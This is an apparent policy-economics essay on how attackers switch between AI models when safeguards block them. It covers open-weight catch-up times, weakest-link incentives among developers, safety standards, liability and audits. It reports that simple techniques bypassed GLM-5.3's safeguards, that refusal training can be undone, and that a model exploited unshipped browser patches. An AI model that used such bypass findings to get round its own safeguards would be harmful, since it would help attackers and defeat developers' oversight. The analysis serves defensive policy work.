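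The last row is close to the real situation. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that once weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor use or ban anyone, and users can often undo the refusal training. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the hacking and dual-use biology tasks it was given by the nonprofit SaferAI. Its successor, GLM-5.3, came with more safeguards, but *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that simple techniques got past them 64% to 100% of the time. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, who wrote it, work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai.

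Switching can even save attackers money on computing. AISI estimates that a long simulated network attack costs about $85 to run on Claude Opus 4.6, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far into the network as the other two.

### Protecting what weaker models can't do

Safeguards on the most capable models still matter because other models are less useful to attackers. If an attack using model *i* is worth *V*ᵢ and jailbreaking that model costs *c*ᵢ, the attacker picks the model with the highest *V*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ. Suppose an attack is worth $10,000 with the most capable model and $4,000 with an unguarded open-weight one. Until a jailbreak costs $6,000, stronger safeguards reduce the attacker's profit but don't change the attack. Above $6,000, the attacker switches to the open-weight model, the harm falls to what that model makes possible, and raising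 the cost of a jailbreak further prevents no additional harm.

Real attackers differ in how much more they gain from the capable model, so there is no single threshold. An attacker who values an attack at $100,000 with the capable model and $4,000 with the weaker one will pay up to $96,000 for a jailbreak. Very strong safeguards therefore make the most sense for capabilities that only the newest models have.

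### How long does the lead last?

A safeguard of this kind loses its value when an unguarded model catches up. The newest estimate for cybersecurity is in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Lee and Barry (2026) of the research group Epoch AI. They found in October that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on their index, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

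Across all capabilities, closed models have a shorter lead. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The gap at release is more useful here, because attackers get the weights then. Kimi's gap at release was 64 days. Other major releases arrived between 71 and 175 days after a closed model had reached the same score.

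These figures may understate the lead. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't train for. But an average is a poor guide to any particular skill, and nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for biological weapons.

Suppose a new model's extra abilities would lead to $50 million of harm a month if anyone could use them. A safeguard that holds for six and a half months prevents $325 million, and one that holds for three months prevents $150 million. Making a safeguard last longer than the model's lead over open-weight models adds nothing. A patient attacker can also wait for the next open-weight release. But as long as frontier models keep improving, each new one starts another lead, so safeguards always protect the newest few months of capability.

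Defenders can also use the delay to look for vulnerabilities. Anthropic first released Claude Mythos Preview, its model with strong hacking skills, only to selected defenders. According to Fasano and colleagues, these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before a comparable open-weight model appeared about five months later. If work like this removed 40% of the later harm for two years, it would prevent another $480 million of harm in the example, more than the delay itself prevents. On a smaller scale, Z.ai planned to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

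Finding a flaw protects users only once they have installed the fix. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet shipped. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Software companies could therefore use part of the window to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. The window is probably worth less in biology, since vaccines and controls on dangerous materials take longer than six months to put in place.

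### The weakest defender and the best

If attackers go wherever the defences are weakest, one careless developer can undo everyone else's work. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Varian compares three cases, in which safety depends on the sum of several people's efforts, on the highest effort or on the lowest.

In an example with two developers, each unit of effort costs 1, and avoiding a disaster is worth 20 to developer A and 2 to developer B. The chance of avoiding the disaster is 1 − e^(−*x*), where *x* is the effort that counts. Acting alone, each developer would add effort until its marginal benefit fell to 1, at *x* = ln 20 ≈ 3.0 for A and *x* = ln 2 ≈ 0.7 for B.

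| Safety depends on | A's effort | B's effort | Chance of avoiding disaster | Chance if they maximised their joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sum | 3.0 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| The highest effort | 3.0 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| The lowest effort | 0.7 | 0.7 | 50% | 91% |

When the sum or the highest effort counts, B free rides on A by making no effort. This does little damage here because A cares so much. When the lowest effort counts, A has no reason to do more than B, so safety falls to the level that B, the less motivated developer, would choose. It could fall further, because any equal pair of efforts below 0.7 is also a Nash equilibrium.

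Varian shows that the shortfall in the last row comes from the differences between the developers. If both had the same costs and the same amount to lose, they would voluntarily choose what is best for them jointly. When developers' costs differ, safety gets worse as their number grows, because it depends on the developer with the highest cost of effort. This is a concern for the AI industry, which has many developers with very different views of the risk.

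AI safety has elements of all three cases. When jailbreaking any model would serve an attacker equally well, safety depends on the developer who makes the least effort. Research on better filters is closer to the highest-effort case, since everyone can copy a published method. Varian's model assumes that every developer loses something when the system fails. But a developer may lose very little when a rival's model helps an attacker, which makes free riding more tempting than the table suggests.

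### Why attackers ignore many weak targets

Millions of people use bad passwords and most come to no harm, which suggests that a single weak link is not enough to bring harm. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, explain this by the attacker's need to profit. Someone who attacks people in bulk has to make a profit on average over everyone they try, including those who turn out to be well defended.

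Their example is a bank customer who uses their dog's name as a password. Suppose one customer in 1,000 does this, each such account is worth $2,000, and finding out a dog's name costs $5. Attacking a million customers then brings in $2 million and costs $5 million. The attacker can't tell in advance which 1,000 customers have the weak password, so nobody robs them.

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that an attacker who has to spend effort on each person needs victims who are visibly richer than most. Fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, so these attackers skip nearly everyone.

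This argument is about victims, and it applies poorly to the choice of an AI model. An attacker can try the few leading models in an afternoon and keep using a weak one for attack after attack, so the attacker's success doesn't depend on the models' average strength. The argument does show that an easy jailbreak need not lead to much crime, because the attack that follows must still be profitable.

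AI may change that too. If a model could find a dog's name for 50 cents, the same attack would earn $1.5 million. The success of AI-personalised phishing emails suggests this is already happening to some extent. The argument also doesn't cover people who want to cause harm and don't care about profit.

### Who bears the loss?

Moore and Anderson (2011), in *Economics and Internet Security*, observe that systems often fail because the organisations defending them don't bear the full costs of failure. Gordon and Loeb's formula shows how much this matters. If E is the expected loss to everyone and the developer bears a share *b* of it, the developer will spend

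*z* = ln(*kb*E)/*k*.

Suppose E is $100 million a year and *k* is 0.5 per million dollars, so each million removes about 39% of the remaining risk.

| Developer's share of the loss | Developer's spending | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $7.8 million | $2 million |
| 10% | $3.2 million | $20 million |
| 5% | $1.8 million | $40 million |
| 2% | 0 | $100 million |

A developer that bears a tenth of the loss saves $4.6 million compared with spending the amount that is best for everyone, but leaves an extra $18 million of expected harm. This choice is rational for the developer because most of the harm falls on people who have no say in its budget.

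If a fraction *d* of the attacks that a developer prevents move to other models and do the same harm there, its spending helps society less, and the best amount for society falls to ln(*k*(1 − *d*)E)/*k*. The developer spends too little if *b* is smaller than 1 − *d*, and too much if it is larger. With a 10% share, its $3.2 million would be the right amount if 90% of the prevented attacks moved to other models. If 95% did, the best amount would be $1.8 million.

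A developer can therefore profit from driving attackers to a competitor. In Majumdar and Chavan's game, the attacker's best expected profit is (*v*/μ)(1 − *s*)², where *s* is the developer's chance of winning the race. In the example with θ = 4 and a repair rate of 1, full deterrence requires a discovery rate of 4. If the attacker can earn 0.25 from another model, a rate of 2.25 is enough to make them leave. At a price of 1.5 per unit, this costs the developer 1.88 instead of 4.50, but the attacks continue elsewhere.

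A developer may spend too much on blocking routine attacks that other models support equally well, and too little on guarding dangerous abilities that only its own model has. A larger budget fixes only the underspending.

### A minimum standard

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards in July 2026 to address the weak-link problem. A model meets Version 1.0 if no known or easily discovered attack of the covered kinds reliably gets it to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Timm and colleagues recommend ways to meet the standard, including separate filters for requests and answers, monitors that read the model's reasoning, and testing against combinations of jailbreaks.

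The standard requires only defences that other developers already use, so a company can't easily object that it is impossible to meet. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems. In Varian's terms, that requirement would raise the lowest effort, which the stronger developers can't do by spending more on their own models.

There are good objections to the standard. Version 1.0 leaves out adaptive attacks, so a model can pass and still be vulnerable to a skilled attacker. Developers may train for the listed techniques. They could also do well by making their models refuse too much, since the leaderboard ranks models by how well they resist attacks. Most seriously, the standard relies heavily on filters and monitors, which anyone running an open-weight model on their own computers can leave out. The standard can close the gap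 between closed models, but it may not keep attackers from abilities that open-weight models already have.

### Sharing reports of jailbreaks

Developers could also tell each other about the jailbreaks they find. Four developers with a discovery rate of 1 each would together reach the rate of 4 that deters the attacker in Majumdar and Chavan's example, without extra testing. This assumes that all four models have the same weakness and that every developer fixes it immediately.

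Anthropic has invited feedback from industry and others on its draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. A common scale would help developers decide which reports are urgent. But sharing information about a weakness puts a developer that is slow to fix it in more danger once many people know about it, as with the unshipped Firefox fixes.

Sharing may also encourage free riding. In Varian's model, when identical developers benefit from the sum of their efforts, total effort stays the same however many developers there are. Four developers that share everything might each do only a quarter of the testing they would do alone, so an agreement to share should probably require a minimum amount of testing.

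### Liability and audits

If developers had to pay for the harm their models help cause, their share of the loss would rise towards 100%, and the formula would give the right budget. Varian finds, however, that the best legal rule depends on how the parties' efforts combine. If security depends on the sum of their efforts, a rule that makes the party that can prevent harm most cheaply pay for all of it works. This rule can fail if security depends on the lowest effort, because a party that expects full compensation has no reason to be careful, and one careless party is enough to make the system fail. Varian recommends a negligence rule for that case, so that only parties that fall below a set standard of care have to pay.

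In the example with two developers, the standard would be an effort of 2.4. If A meets it, B will too, because falling short would make B liable for A's loss of 20 on top of its own loss of 2. Something like FAR.AI's standard could give courts a starting point, though a minimum that every developer can already meet may be well below the best level of care.

Liability has practical limits. A court would have to decide whether the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. No company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. When someone runs a downloaded model privately, there may be no record of which model they used, and its developer may be in another country. Strict liability could also push developers to block more legitimate requests, unless they had to pay for the harm caused by blocking them.

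Audits could help establish whether a developer has been careful. In July 2026, Illinois passed a law requiring yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An auditor can see test results that a company would not publish, which makes it harder for the company to overstate its safeguards. But open-weight models may match a system before its next audit, since they trail by only three to seven months. An audit also improves safeguards only if the auditor tests them and somebody acts on the results. Developers the law doesn't cover may still have the weakest safeguards, and attackers can switch to their models.

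### The case for looser safeguards

Some people conclude that strict safeguards mostly hurt legitimate users, who put up with refusals, identity checks and delays while determined attackers download an unguarded model. Z.ai makes a related argument for open release, saying that small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools without depending on a few companies for access, as Baptista and Chen reported in August 2026.

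Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, questions how much harm the safeguards were preventing. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed, and argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos had been open in April. After a wave of critical software flaws in October, Lambert still largely holds this view but is now "nervous about it", and thinks that "fine" may understate how expensive and turbulent the period ahead will be. The damage so far may have been limited partly because defenders had already had months to find and fix flaws, in which case GLM-5.3's quiet first month is partly evidence for the value of a delay.

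The argument also assumes that attackers are determined, and many aren't. Most attackers in Talos's logs used closed models, although unguarded ones were available. Each refusal makes some people give up, and each further attempt on a closed model gives its developer another chance to notice the attacker. Nobody has measured what share of attackers switch successfully, and the case for strict filters depends heavily on that number. In the earlier example, a filter had to prevent $210 of harm per blocked request to justify its false positives. That figure rises to $2,100 if nine out of ten blocked attackers get equally good help elsewhere.

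When attackers can switch to another model, a developer can loosen its filters for tasks that open-weight models already do equally well and keep them strict for what only its newest model can do. The developer would then have to review its filters after every major open-weight release. It would also have to accept that some attackers will come back to the closed model for routine help, which could embarrass the developer even if it causes no additional harm.
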